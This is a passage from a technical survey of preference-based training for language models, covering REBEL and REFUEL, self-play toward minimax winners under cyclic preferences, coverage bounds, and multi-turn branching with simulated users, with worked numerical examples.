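Swamy and colleagues' guarantee applies to any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose total shortfall Reg(T) against the best fixed choice grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Mirror descent with a suitable step size meets this condition. The average of the algorithm's T policies is then a minimax winner to within an error of 2Reg(T)/T. They tested the approach on simulated robot control, including a task where combining the preferences of several subpopulations produced a cycle. Self-play consistently found the minimax winner, whereas training on a learned reward always ended in a deterministic policy.

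### A third response as the common opponent

REBEL could estimate r_t for each response from many comparisons and then run its usual regression. Gao and colleagues propose something cheaper, with a single opponent for both responses in a pair. They draw y from π_t, y' from the base distribution μ, and a third response y'' from π_t, and minimise

( (1/η) [ ln( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − ln( π_θ(y'|x) / π_t(y'|x) ) ] − [ l(x,y,y'') − l(x,y',y'') ] )².

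For a given y and y', the target is random because y'' is. Its mean is l(x,y,π_t) − l(x,y',π_t), which is the relative reward r_t(x,y) − r_t(x,y'). A squared loss is lowest at the conditional mean, so the noise from y'' doesn't change which policy minimises the expected loss. This requires y'' to be independent of y and y' given x.

The noise can still be large compared with the signal. In the cycle with certain wins and a policy of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the target for the pair a and b is 1 if y'' is a or b, and −2 if y'' is c, which beats a and loses to b. The mean is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, while the standard deviation is 1.2. Averaging over several opponents for each pair would reduce the noise but require more queries to the preference model.

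When y and y' both come from π_t, the third response is unnecessary. We can regress the same log-ratio difference directly onto l(x,y,y'). To see why, write f(y) for a response's log-ratio divided by η, and expand the squared loss. The target interacts with the policy only through the cross term. For the direct regression, this is

E[ (f(y) − f(y')) l(y,y') ] = E[ f(y) r_t(y) ] + E[ f(y') r_t(y') ] = 2 E[ f r_t ],

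where the sign of the second part flips because l(y,y') = −l(y',y). For the three-response version, it is

E[ (f(y) − f(y')) (r_t(y) − r_t(y')) ] = 2 E[ f r_t ] − 2 E[f] E[r_t] = 2 E[ f r_t ],

because the mean of r_t is zero. The two expected losses therefore differ only by a constant, and the same policy minimises both, even if the network can't fit the targets exactly.

The regression can't fit the direct targets when preferences form a cycle. The log-ratio differences between a and b, b and c, and c and a always add up to zero, but the direct targets add up to 3 when each response is certain to beat the next. The regression keeps only r_t, the part of the preferences that a score for each response can express.

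The shortcut fails when μ differs from π_t, because it then scores the policy's own responses against μ. Suppose the current policy answers a, b and c with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the second response comes from a dataset where the probabilities are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The best response against the policy is c, but against the dataset a scores highest and c lowest. With η = 1, the correct update takes the policy to about (0.54, 0.22, 0.24), while the direct regression takes it to about (0.69, 0.21, 0.11), cutting the probability of c by almost half when it should rise.

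Sometimes the only feedback is a label o, which is 1 if the first response in a comparison wins and 0 if it loses. For this case Gao and colleagues print the target as o(y,y') − o(y',y''). The first label should compare y with y'', so that both responses face the same opponent. The scale is also off, because a label's mean is P = (1 + l)/2, so the difference between two labels has only half the intended mean. The correct target is

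2 [ o(y,y'') − o(y',y'') ].

When both responses come from π_t, the slip in the printed target only shrinks the fitted log-ratios to three-quarters of their proper size, because the cross term is 1.5 E[f r_t] instead of 2 E[f r_t]. If μ is a dataset, the printed target compares y with the dataset's responses, so it has the same fault as the direct regression.

### A cycle worked through

Exact self-play updates can move a policy away from the minimax winner. In the cycle with certain wins, start from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and set η = 1. The rewards are

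- a: 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1,
- b: 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3,
- c: 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

Multiplying each probability by exp(reward) gives 0.553, 0.222 and 0.244, which add up to 1.019. The next policy is therefore (0.542, 0.218, 0.240). The probability of c has risen towards a third, but those of a and b have both moved away from it. Further steps continue as follows:

| Policy | a | b | c | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
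| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.40 |
| After 1 step | 0.542 | 0.218 | 0.240 | 0.65 |
| After 5 steps | 0.179 | 0.158 | 0.663 | 0.97 |
| After 10 steps | 0.104 | 0.805 | 0.092 | 1.43 |
| Average of the first ten policies | 0.274 | 0.307 | 0.419 | 0.29 |

As each response in turn becomes common, the policy shifts toward the response that beats it, overshooting further each time. After ten steps the policy answers b 80 per cent of the time, and an opponent that always answers a would win more than 80 per cent of the comparisons.

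This isn't an accident of the starting point or the step size. Let u be the uniform policy. The three rewards always add up to zero, so the update formula gives

KL(u ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(u ‖ π_t) + ln Z_t, where Z_t = E_{π_t}[ exp(η r_t) ].

The exponential is convex and r_t has a mean of zero under π_t, so Z_t is at least 1. It equals 1 only if the rewards are all equal, which here means the policy is already uniform. Otherwise, every exact step increases the KL divergence from the minimax winner. A smaller η slows the outward spiral but can't reverse it.

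The average policy is much better than the last one because the excesses partly cancel. This is also why the theory covers the average. The preference function is linear in the opponent, so an opponent's average margin over the T policies equals its margin over their mixture:

(1/T) Σ_t l(π,π_t) = l(π,π̂), where π̂ is the average policy.

The no-regret property keeps the left-hand side small for every opponent π, so no opponent can beat π̂ by much, but it doesn't guarantee the same for any individual π_t.

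In practice, people deploy the last policy or a good checkpoint. To deploy the average policy, they would have to keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each response, because averaging the networks' weights doesn't average their probabilities. Choosing a checkpoint by its score on held-out prompts is less reliable when preferences are cyclic than with an ordinary reward, because a checkpoint that does well against one opponent can lose badly to another.

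A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to this cycle gives all three responses the same reward if the training data compare each pair equally often, because every response then has as many wins as losses. REBEL's targets are then zero, so the policy doesn't change. Its duality gap stays at 0.40, which is worse than the self-play average's but far better than the tenth self-play policy's.

If some pairs appear more often than others, the reward model breaks the tie arbitrarily. Suppose both responses in each pair are sampled from a distribution with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a, b and c. The fitted reward of c is then 0.21 higher than that of a, which is 0.86 higher than that of b. Repeated updates on this fixed reward would push all the probability to c, which loses every comparison with b. The duality gap would rise to 2, its maximum.

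### Theorem 2 and its coverage condition

Gao and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends their guarantee to preferences when the regression has errors. If the mean squared error is at most ε at every iteration, the average policy satisfies

DG(π̂) ≤ 4A √( ln|Y| / T ) + 2 √( 10 C_μ ε ).

A and |Y| are defined as in Theorem 1. The proof is nearly the same, with r_t in place of r, and the factor of two comes from the definition of the duality gap. The important change is that the coverage coefficient C_μ is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all policies π, whereas C in Theorem 1 compares μ with a single policy of interest.

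A duality gap is measured against every possible opponent, so training has to cover every possible opponent too. Suppose the data contain only a and b. Always answering a looks unbeatable because the data don't include c, which would beat it. Gao and colleagues cite results on other two-player games proving that covering only the equilibrium policy isn't enough. They conjecture that their stronger condition is necessary for general preferences, but they leave the exact requirement open.

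For text, C_μ is enormous. The set of all policies includes one that always gives the least likely response under μ, so C_μ is at least the number of possible responses, which is about 10^249 for 53-token summaries. A duality gap cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 10^−250.

The proof supports a more useful bound that applies to one opponent at a time. An opponent π has a margin over the average policy of at most 2A√(ln|Y|/T) + √(10Cε), where C measures only how well μ covers π. If μ is the initial model and π is that model restricted to the best 5 per cent of its own answers, C is 20. The theorem can therefore limit losses to opponents that resemble the training data, but it doesn't rule out that some text unlike that data would beat the policy.

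A KL penalty to the initial model also restricts the set of possible opponents. As with KL-regularised rewards, it limits how much more likely any response can be under the best reply than under the initial model. Because l spans a range of 2, a penalty of γ caps the increase at a factor of e^{2/γ}. For the γ of 0.05 in the summarisation runs, that cap is still enormous, at about 2 × 10^17.

### Preference models that can represent a cycle

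Gao and colleagues trained only on rewards, so their paper has no experiment with the three-response objective. Using it requires a preference model that can represent cycles. The usual kind takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs a probability. That probability can depend on the order of the responses, and comparing every pair among K responses takes on the order of K² queries. Five responses make ten pairs, which require ten queries, or twenty if we check both orders, whereas a reward model needs only five.

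*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by giving each response a vector and computing preferences from pairs of vectors. In two dimensions, the log-odds of y_i over y_j are the product of the vectors' lengths and sin(θ_j − θ_i), where θ is a vector's angle. Three vectors of equal length at 0, 120 and 240 degrees represent a cycle, because each is 120 degrees behind the next and is therefore preferred to it. The model runs once per response, as a reward model does. On cyclic test data it was almost always right, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

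Two dimensions aren't always enough to represent preferences that contain a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* added a fourth response that beats all three members of a cycle, and the two-dimensional version then failed to learn the cycle. In two dimensions, a response beats only those less than 180 degrees ahead of it. The fourth response therefore needs the other three to lie within one half-circle, but the members of a cycle must be spread around the whole circle. Higher-dimensional versions combine several such planes and can represent any pattern of preferences.

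Zhang and colleagues also trained language models on these preference scores and reported gains over Bradley-Terry rewards on AlpacaEval 2.0. Their preference model scored higher on RewardBench too, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is known to be better. That benchmark doesn't test cyclic preferences, so part of the advantage may come from a more flexible model.

### Making the last policy converge

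The outward spiral is a known weakness of mirror descent in games. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) credits 2018 work with showing that many standard algorithms converge on average but not in their last iterate. One remedy is a KL penalty to a fixed policy, which REBEL already has available.

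Put the penalty inside the reward, as in the summarisation runs, and let the initial policy be uniform. In the cycle with certain wins, linearising the update shows that an exact step near the uniform policy multiplies the distance from it by

√( (1 − ηγ)² + η²/3 ).

Without a penalty, the factor is above 1 for every η. With η = γ = 0.5, it is 0.80, so the policy spirals inwards. A small penalty works only with small steps. For γ = 0.05, the factor is 0.997 at η = 0.1 and 1.11 at η = 1, so the values of η and γ from the summarisation runs would not stabilise this cycle.

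The policy converges to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game. If the initial policy isn't uniform, this equilibrium lies between the initial policy and the minimax winner, and a stronger penalty moves it closer to the initial policy.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, tested this remedy on language models. They started from SPPO, a self-play method that fits each response's log-ratio separately, with a constant in place of the normaliser, and added a penalty for moving away from the initial model. For exact updates with a small enough step size, they proved that the last policy converges to the penalised equilibrium. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for response length, the penalty changed the win rates as follows:

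| Base model | SPPO | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| LLaMA-8B | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma | 50.5% | 51.8% |

These gains may not come from handling cyclic preferences. SPPO's experiments used PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, and Tang and colleagues motivate the penalty mainly as a way to keep the policy from exploiting an inaccurate judge. The penalty would help in that way even if every preference were transitive.

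Another remedy is to anticipate how the opponent will change. *Optimistic* mirror descent replaces r_t with 2r_t − r_{t−1}, which assumes that the reward will change again by the same amount as in the last step. In the example cycle with η = 0.5, an ordinary step near the uniform policy increases the distance from that policy by 4 per cent, whereas optimistic steps eventually reduce the distance by about 5 per cent each. REBEL could estimate this target by drawing one opponent from π_t and another from the previous policy, which requires keeping one extra model.

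Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that the optimistic method's last policy converges to the original minimax winner, with no penalty to shift the solution. After an initial phase, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Their proof assumes a minimax winner that gives every response nonzero probability. This holds in the three-response cycle but is implausible for text, where nearly all possible strings are gibberish that should have zero probability.

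*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) lists Iterative Nash Policy Optimization and Extragradient Preference Optimization among the methods for general preferences that aim for guarantees about the last policy. The three-response version of REBEL has no such guarantee unless we add a penalty or an optimistic correction.

### How often preferences are cyclic

Gao and colleagues write that intransitive preferences are common in practice, citing high disagreement among annotators as evidence. But annotators can disagree without their preferences forming a cycle. If 60 per cent of people prefer a to b, 60 per cent prefer b to c, and 69 per cent prefer a to c, people disagree about every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry reward fits almost perfectly. To detect a cycle, we need all three comparisons among three responses to the same prompt, and many preference datasets have only one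 comparison per prompt.

Cycles are possible in theory, and their estimated frequency depends on what is assumed about the population. If three people each choose one of the six rankings of three responses at random, the majority preference forms a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, under random rankings, the chance of at least one cycle rises with the number of responses, and a language model has an astronomical number of possible responses. But people's rankings are far from random, since nearly everyone prefers a correct, fluent answer to gibberish. A cycle among bad answers also has no effect on the minimax winner if some good answer beats them all.

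Most direct measurements of cyclic preferences concern language models acting as judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three models to compare long answers to the same question. Among the triples of answers that could reveal a cycle, GPT-4o's choices formed one 4.7 per cent of the time, Llama-4's 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5's 15.3 per cent. Random choices would form a cycle 25 per cent of the time. The models' cycles matter for self-play because such judges often supply the preferences. However, some of them are plain errors, as the same study found that swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Llama-4 and Gemini-2.5.

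Random errors don't explain all of the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether models' choices could come from a single ranking with independent noise, and rejected this for every combination of model and dataset. The test looked for violations of *strong stochastic transitivity*, the rule that if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a should beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. A violation rules out Bradley-Terry, but a may still beat c more often than not. The result therefore shows that a single reward describes the preferences poorly, but not that majority cycles are common.

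*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its voters were metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, and its candidates were language models. It counted a subject if any set of three metrics produced a cycle. The result is weak evidence of how often people's preferences are cyclic.

Human votes show less evidence of cycles, at least between whole models. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, computed the maximal lottery from votes on LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. It put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was no cycle at the top. Pooling votes over many prompts could hide cycles among the responses to each one, and how often human raters produce such cycles remains poorly measured.

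### The case for staying with rewards

Some inconsistent labels are mistakes, which a reward model helps to smooth out. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) acknowledges that preferences are partly cyclic but approximates them with a Bradley-Terry model. It corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles at odds with a trusted reward model. Its combination of human and machine labelling agreed with human judgements 93 per cent of the time on objective questions, compared with 81 per cent for human annotation alone. On subjective questions, the figures were 84 and 76 per cent. The comparison covers the whole labelling pipeline, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how cycles are treated. The approach is also risky when a cycle reflects real disagreement among users, because correcting it overrules some of them.

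Maximizing a reward can favor a different option from the minimax winner even when preferences contain no cycle, and the reward-maximizing option is sometimes easier to defend. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates five voters, two who rank three options R, G, B and three who rank them B, R, G. B beats each of the others by three votes to two, and training for the maximal lottery converged to it. Training on a reward led to R instead, because R wins seven of its ten comparisons and B wins only six. The paper counts this as a failure of reward-based training, but R is everyone's first or second choice, while B is the last choice of two voters, so a developer who wants broadly acceptable answers might prefer R.

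*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a formal argument on the other side, for populations in which each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards. It compares rules by their *distortion*, the factor by which the best achievable average reward can exceed the average reward a rule delivers. Among rules that use only anonymous pairwise choices, maximal lotteries have the lowest possible worst-case distortion, up to lower-order terms. This guarantee is for the worst population, and optimizing a reward may still do better on a typical one.

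Self-play can still collapse onto one of two equally preferred responses, a problem that its supporters attribute to rewards. Swamy and colleagues describe a population split evenly between two responses, where a small error in the reward model puts one slightly ahead. Training then shifts all probability to that response, leaving half the users dissatisfied. A preference model can make the same error. If it estimates l(a,b) as 0.01 when the true value is 0, the difference r_t(a) − r_t(b) is 0.01 whatever the policy's probabilities, and repeated updates drive the probability of a to one. With either kind of feedback, preserving both responses requires a KL penalty or something else that keeps the policy diverse.

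Minimax winners can also be sensitive to small changes in the voters or the responses. Khalaf and colleagues show that a small change in the mix of voters can greatly change a maximal lottery, even if the majority's choice on every pair stays the same. Adding an exact copy of a response leaves the probabilities of the other responses unchanged, but adding a near copy can alter them, and a language model can paraphrase any answer in many ways. Bradley-Terry rankings can also change when a candidate is duplicated.

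The benefit of allowing for cycles depends on how varied the voters are and on what else the method gets wrong. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) compared Bradley-Terry and equilibrium methods for choosing among language models on each prompt. In simulations, they did about equally well with one voter, but the equilibrium method did better with three or more differing voters. On a benchmark with ten language models and three constructed judges, taking account of the prompt mattered more than allowing for cycles. The best opponent's advantage was 0.380 against the equilibrium method, 0.395 against the best Bradley-Terry method, and 0.423 against a maximal lottery that ignored the prompt.

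## Regressing onto future reward in multi-turn conversations

REBEL treats each response as the end of an episode. In a multi-turn conversation, however, an early reply can matter mostly through its effect on later turns. A clarifying question, for example, may seem unhelpful by itself but lead to a much better answer two turns later. REFUEL, the multi-turn extension of REBEL by Gao and colleagues, therefore compares two candidate replies by how the rest of the conversation goes after each one.

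### The problem with training only on the last turn

The simplest way to apply a single-turn method to recorded dialogues is to treat everything before the assistant's last reply as the prompt and train only on that reply. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO this way on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues.

The earlier replies in such prompts come from whatever system produced the dataset, whereas in use the trained model writes them itself. Suppose the recorded assistant gets the first step of a problem wrong 5 per cent of the time and the trained model gets it wrong 30 per cent of the time. Early mistakes then appear in 5 per cent of training prompts but 30 per cent of real conversations, and the model has had little practice in recovering from them. This mismatch between the inputs in training and in use is called *covariate shift*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed it in 2011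 for systems that learn by copying an expert, where small errors lead the learner into situations that the expert's examples don't cover. It remains a concern for software agents, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) addresses it by collecting fresh runs in every round from a mixture of policies and having a stronger model label them.

Last-turn training also gives the model no reason to set up later turns well, because the reply it trains is always the final one.

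### Branching at a random turn

Let the state s_h be the transcript up to and including the user's message at turn h, and let y_h be the model's reply. The user's next message is random. After H turns, a reward model gives the whole conversation a single score. The *Q-value* Q_t(s_h,y_h) is the expected final score if the model replies with y_h and then follows its current policy π_t.

With Q_t in place of the reward, the exact update at each state has the same form as before:

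π_{t+1}(y_h|s_h) = π_t(y_h|s_h) exp( η Q_t(s_h,y_h) ) / Z(s_h).

As in REBEL, Z(s_h) cancels between two replies to the same transcript. The Q-values are unknown, but REFUEL can estimate their difference by letting the conversation continue after each reply. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of opening prompts and, for each one, a number of turns H and a branching turn h.
2. Let π_t converse with the user up to turn h. This is the *roll-in*.
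3. Sample two replies, y_h and y'_h, from π_t to the same transcript.
4. Continue both conversations with π_t to turn H, and score each whole conversation to get r and r'.
5. Fit the new policy by minimising, over the batch,

( (1/η) [ ln( π_θ(y_h|s_h) / π_t(y_h|s_h) ) − ln( π_θ(y'_h|s_h) / π_t(y'_h|s_h) ) ] − [ r − r' ] )².

Only the two replies at the branching turn enter the loss. The later replies just help to measure how good those two were.

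In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues drew the conversation length H uniformly from 1 to 5 and the branching turn h uniformly from 1 to H. On average, each pair requires five model replies and three user messages after the opening prompt. In 46 per cent of pairs, the branching turn is the last, so there are no future rewards to include and the target is an ordinary relative reward.

A language model can easily go back to turn h because it only needs the partial transcript as its prompt. A person can't continue the same conversation twice without remembering the first attempt, so REFUEL needs a simulated user or a list of questions fixed in advance.

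Q_t assumes the old policy handles the later turns, although the update changes the policy at those turns too. An exact update still can't lower the expected final reward, because it makes the new policy's average advantage over the old one zero or positive at every state. The total gain is the sum of these average advantages over turns, on the transcripts the new policy reaches.

### Why the difference in final rewards is unbiased, and how noisy it is

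The average of r over all the ways the conversation could continue after y_h is Q_t(s_h,y_h), by definition. The same holds for r' and y'_h, so

E[ r − r' | s_h, y_h, y'_h ] = Q_t(s_h,y_h) − Q_t(s_h,y'_h).

Noise in the target doesn't change which policy minimises the expected loss, so with enough data the regression fits the difference in Q-values. The same is true of the noise from the random third response in the preference version of REBEL. REFUEL doesn't need a value network or scores for individual turns.

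Suppose reply y asks a clarifying question and reply y' guesses what the user meant. The user responds well to the question with probability 0.7, and the conversation then earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0. After the guess, the chance of success is 0.5. The true difference in Q-values is 0.2, but one pair of continuations can only give these results:

| r − r' | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
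| 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.15 |

The mean is correct at 0.2, but the standard deviation is 0.68. Half the pairs are ties and 15 per cent favour the worse reply. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 46 such pairs. The training loss is also hard to interpret, because the expected loss on this comparison falls only from 0.50 for an unchanged policy to 0.46 for a perfect fit.

Sampling more continuations of each reply reduces the noise. *BranPO* (2026), a method for agents that act over many steps, proves that averaging M continuations divides the variance by M. Four continuations per reply would halve the standard deviation in the example to 0.34. *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (2026) samples four first queries and four continuations of each for a two-turn search agent. REFUEL samples one continuation per reply and relies on the network to average over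 similar conversations.

Gao and colleagues point out that the same branching works with other pairwise methods, such as DPO. But a method that records only which conversation scored higher can learn the wrong preference when outcomes are random. If one reply always leads to a reward of 0.7 and another leads to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 otherwise, the second reply scores higher in 60 per cent of comparisons, even though its expected reward is only 0.6. DPO would favour the second reply, whereas the regression would correctly estimate its expected reward as 0.1 lower.

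### The bound and coverage of conversation states

The guarantee extends Theorem 1 to several turns. With a suitable step size and a uniform initial policy, at least one of the T policies satisfies

J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ 2AH √( ln|Y| / T ) + H √( C_s C_y ε / 2 ),

where J is the expected final reward and |Y| is the number of possible replies at one turn. A again limits the size of the fitted advantages. The regression error ε is measured against the true differences in Q-values, so the randomness of individual continuations doesn't count towards it, though it makes a small ε harder to achieve. Gao and colleagues argue that ε can be small under the weaker completeness condition discussed earlier.

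There are now two coverage coefficients. C_y is the largest ratio between the probabilities that π* and π_t give to a reply. C_s is the largest ratio between their probabilities of reaching a particular transcript. The user's messages have the same probability under both policies once the preceding text is fixed, so they cancel, and C_s depends only on the ratios for the model's earlier replies, which multiply across turns. If π* can make each reply 20 times as likely as π_t does, C_s C_y can reach 20^5, or 3.2 million, by turn five. Keeping the coverage term at 0.1 would then require ε to be below 2.5 × 10^−10. With a ratio of 1.5 per turn, the product is only 7.6, and ε would have to be below about 0.0001.

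The case for rolling in with the current policy instead of using recorded dialogues rests on experiments, because the bound doesn't show that it is better. The bound's proof compares the two policies on transcripts that π* would reach, so recorded transcripts from a very good assistant could give a smaller C_s than the current policy's own.

### Experiments with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues released REFUEL in 2024 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2025. In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, on opening prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B-it simulated the user, and a reward model scored each finished conversation. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with those of the original Llama-3-8B-it on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won at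 each turn. REFUEL's figures are for its second and final iteration.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| REBEL, on-policy roll-in, last turn only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL loss, recorded roll-in, every turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-it, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

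REFUEL had a higher average win rate than every REBEL variant, but the 70B model was far ahead on the first two turns and on average. REFUEL beat it only at turns four and five, by 4.2 and 3.2 points. A win rate over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so these leads are suggestive at best. Llama-3.1-8B-it, a newer 8B release, averaged 55.4 with no further training.

Unlike last-turn training on recorded dialogues, REFUEL rolls in with the current policy and optimises every turn. The REBEL variants make it possible to examine these two changes separately. Gao and colleagues also ran experiments in which the user's questions came from the dataset and stayed the same whatever the model replied. The last two columns show those results as win rates over whole conversations.

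| Roll-in | Turns optimised | UltraInteract, simulated user | HH, fixed questions | UltraInteract, fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last | 51.5 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| On-policy | Last | 54.2 | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| Recorded | Every | 54.2 | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| On-policy | Every (REFUEL) | 56.6 | 82.8 | 79.6 |

With the simulated user, on-policy roll-in and training on every turn contributed about equally. On-policy roll-in added 2.7 points when training covered only the last turn and 2.5 when it covered every turn. Training on every turn added 2.7 points with recorded roll-in and 2.4 with on-policy roll-in. Each change alone also improved the average for DPO and RLOO, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance.

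Other differences confound the roll-in comparison, however. In the recorded data, 54 per cent of dialogues had only one turn and 3 per cent had five, whereas each length made up about 20 per cent of the on-policy data. The last-turn method with recorded roll-in was also trained without the simulated user that was used to test it. The step size η was 1,000 for the REBEL variants in the table, but 100 and then 10 for REFUEL.

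Fixed questions remove the differences in length and in experience with the simulator. On HH, REFUEL beat the best alternative by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference. The clearest evidence for REFUEL is its 6.2-point lead on UltraInteract, which is more than two standard errors.

In these runs, optimising every turn helped only when combined with on-policy roll-in. With recorded roll-in, the result on HH fell by a point, and on UltraInteract the model lost about two thirds of its comparisons with the model it started from. RLOO collapsed in the same way. The reward model's scores, which training was meant to raise, also fell, so the policy wasn't just exploiting errors in the reward model. The cause is unclear.

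### What the simulated user and the judge leave out

The 70B model that simulated the user was prompted to write the user's next question. If the model being trained asks for clarification, it may therefore get another question instead of an answer. This makes it hard for training to reward clarifying questions, even though Gao and colleagues cite the failure to ask them as one of the weaknesses that motivate multi-turn training.

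The sample dialogues included to show REFUEL's more concise replies also contain wrong answers. The first problem asks for the smallest number of square tiles that will cover a floor of 8.47 by 7.77 metres. The largest tile that fits exactly is 7 centimetres wide, so the answer is 13,431. REFUEL's model misread 7 metres 77 as 877 centimetres and answered 933. The simulated user accepted this and asked about other tile sizes. The other three models in the samples also began with wrong answers. GPT-4 was told to choose the better dialogue from a human perspective and was given no reference answer, so the win rates measure its preferences more than correctness.

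*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) later found similar weaknesses in simulated users by comparing 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in a customer-service benchmark. The simulators were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change approach quietly, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents looked more successful than they were with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point scale of resemblance to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

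An agent's success rate can also depend on which model plays the user, varying by up to 9 percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). Problems with a simulator can be hard to detect. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), three sets of tests for simulators all missed a deliberate change that made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. REFUEL's experiments used one simulator and at most five turns, so they don't show how well the gains carry over to real users or longer conversations.

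*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) introduces IterPO, which avoids the need for branching. It trains a network on logged conversations to predict the eventual reward of a reply, then uses the prediction as the reward in ordinary single-turn training. This suits companies that collect a batch of real conversations between updates. IterPO replaces the noise of single continuations with the network's prediction errors, which may be large for kinds of reply that rarely appear in the logs. It scored highest on new scenarios in five of six simulated negotiation games. In a game about dividing items, it scored 0.70, against 0.58 for a version that considered only the current turn. The paper doesn't compare IterPO with REFUEL, and its tests still used a language model to simulate the users.

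### Branching and regression in agents

Few papers seem to reuse REFUEL's loss directly. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make chat models safer over conversations of up to five turns.

REFUEL's two main ingredients, branching and regression, are more often used separately. According to *Turn-PPO* (2025), the usual way to train tool-using agents is to adapt GRPO and give every token in a run the same advantage. A useful search and a wasted one then get equal credit if they occur in the same successful run. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that assigning credit becomes harder as runs get longer. *RTPO* (2026) assigns credit much as REFUEL does, by sampling several replies from the same turn and running each to the end. But it then converts the results into policy-gradient advantages, which it applies only to that turn's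 tokens.

*KARL* (2026) takes the opposite approach for agents that search document collections. It fits log-ratios to rewards with a squared loss, but treats a run of many searches as a single response and excludes tool output from the log-probability. When a run is so long that the agent has to summarise its history, training splits the run at the summaries and gives every segment the reward of the whole run.

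Treating a whole run as one response is easier to justify for document search than for conversation. If the same query always returns the same documents, all the randomness in a run comes from the policy, and the single-turn algebra still applies. In a conversation, the user's replies add randomness that the policy can't control. The exact solution for whole conversations would make user messages that happen to lead to high reward more likely, but the policy can only change its own replies. REFUEL avoids this problem by comparing replies to the same transcript and averaging over what the user might say next.

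## Other ways to handle the normalising constant

Pairing removes ln Z(x), but it needs a second response, and it leaves free how far the two probabilities rise or fall together. Several methods for training reasoning models keep the squared loss but score each response separately, with a number b(x) where the unknown constant belongs:

loss(x,y) = ( (1/η) ln( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − [ r(x,y) − b(x) ] )².

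If b(x) equals (1/η) ln Z(x), the exact update brings this loss to zero. Any other value sets targets that no policy can meet for every response, because the implied probabilities add up to more than one if b(x) is too low and less than one if it is too high.

One toy prompt is enough to compare the methods. Suppose the current policy solves a maths problem 25 per cent of the time, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and η = 4. Then Z = 0.75 + 0.25e⁴ = 14.4, and the correct constant is 0.667. The exact update multiplies the probability of each right answer by 3.8 and each wrong answer by 0.07, so the updated policy solves the problem 94.8 per cent of the time. The same policy minimises REBEL's paired loss.

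### The mean reward, as in the Kimi models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models (2025) with the simplest choice, the mean reward r̄ of the responses sampled for the prompt. It costs nothing beyond sampling a group of responses. For small η it is also nearly correct, because

(1/η) ln Z ≈ r̄ + (η/2) Var(r).

The mean reward is never above the correct constant, and the gap widens with η. In the toy prompt, the mean r̄ is 0.25 and the correct constant is 0.667. Using the mean gives log-ratio targets of 3 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, which imply probabilities that add up to 5.3 instead of 1.

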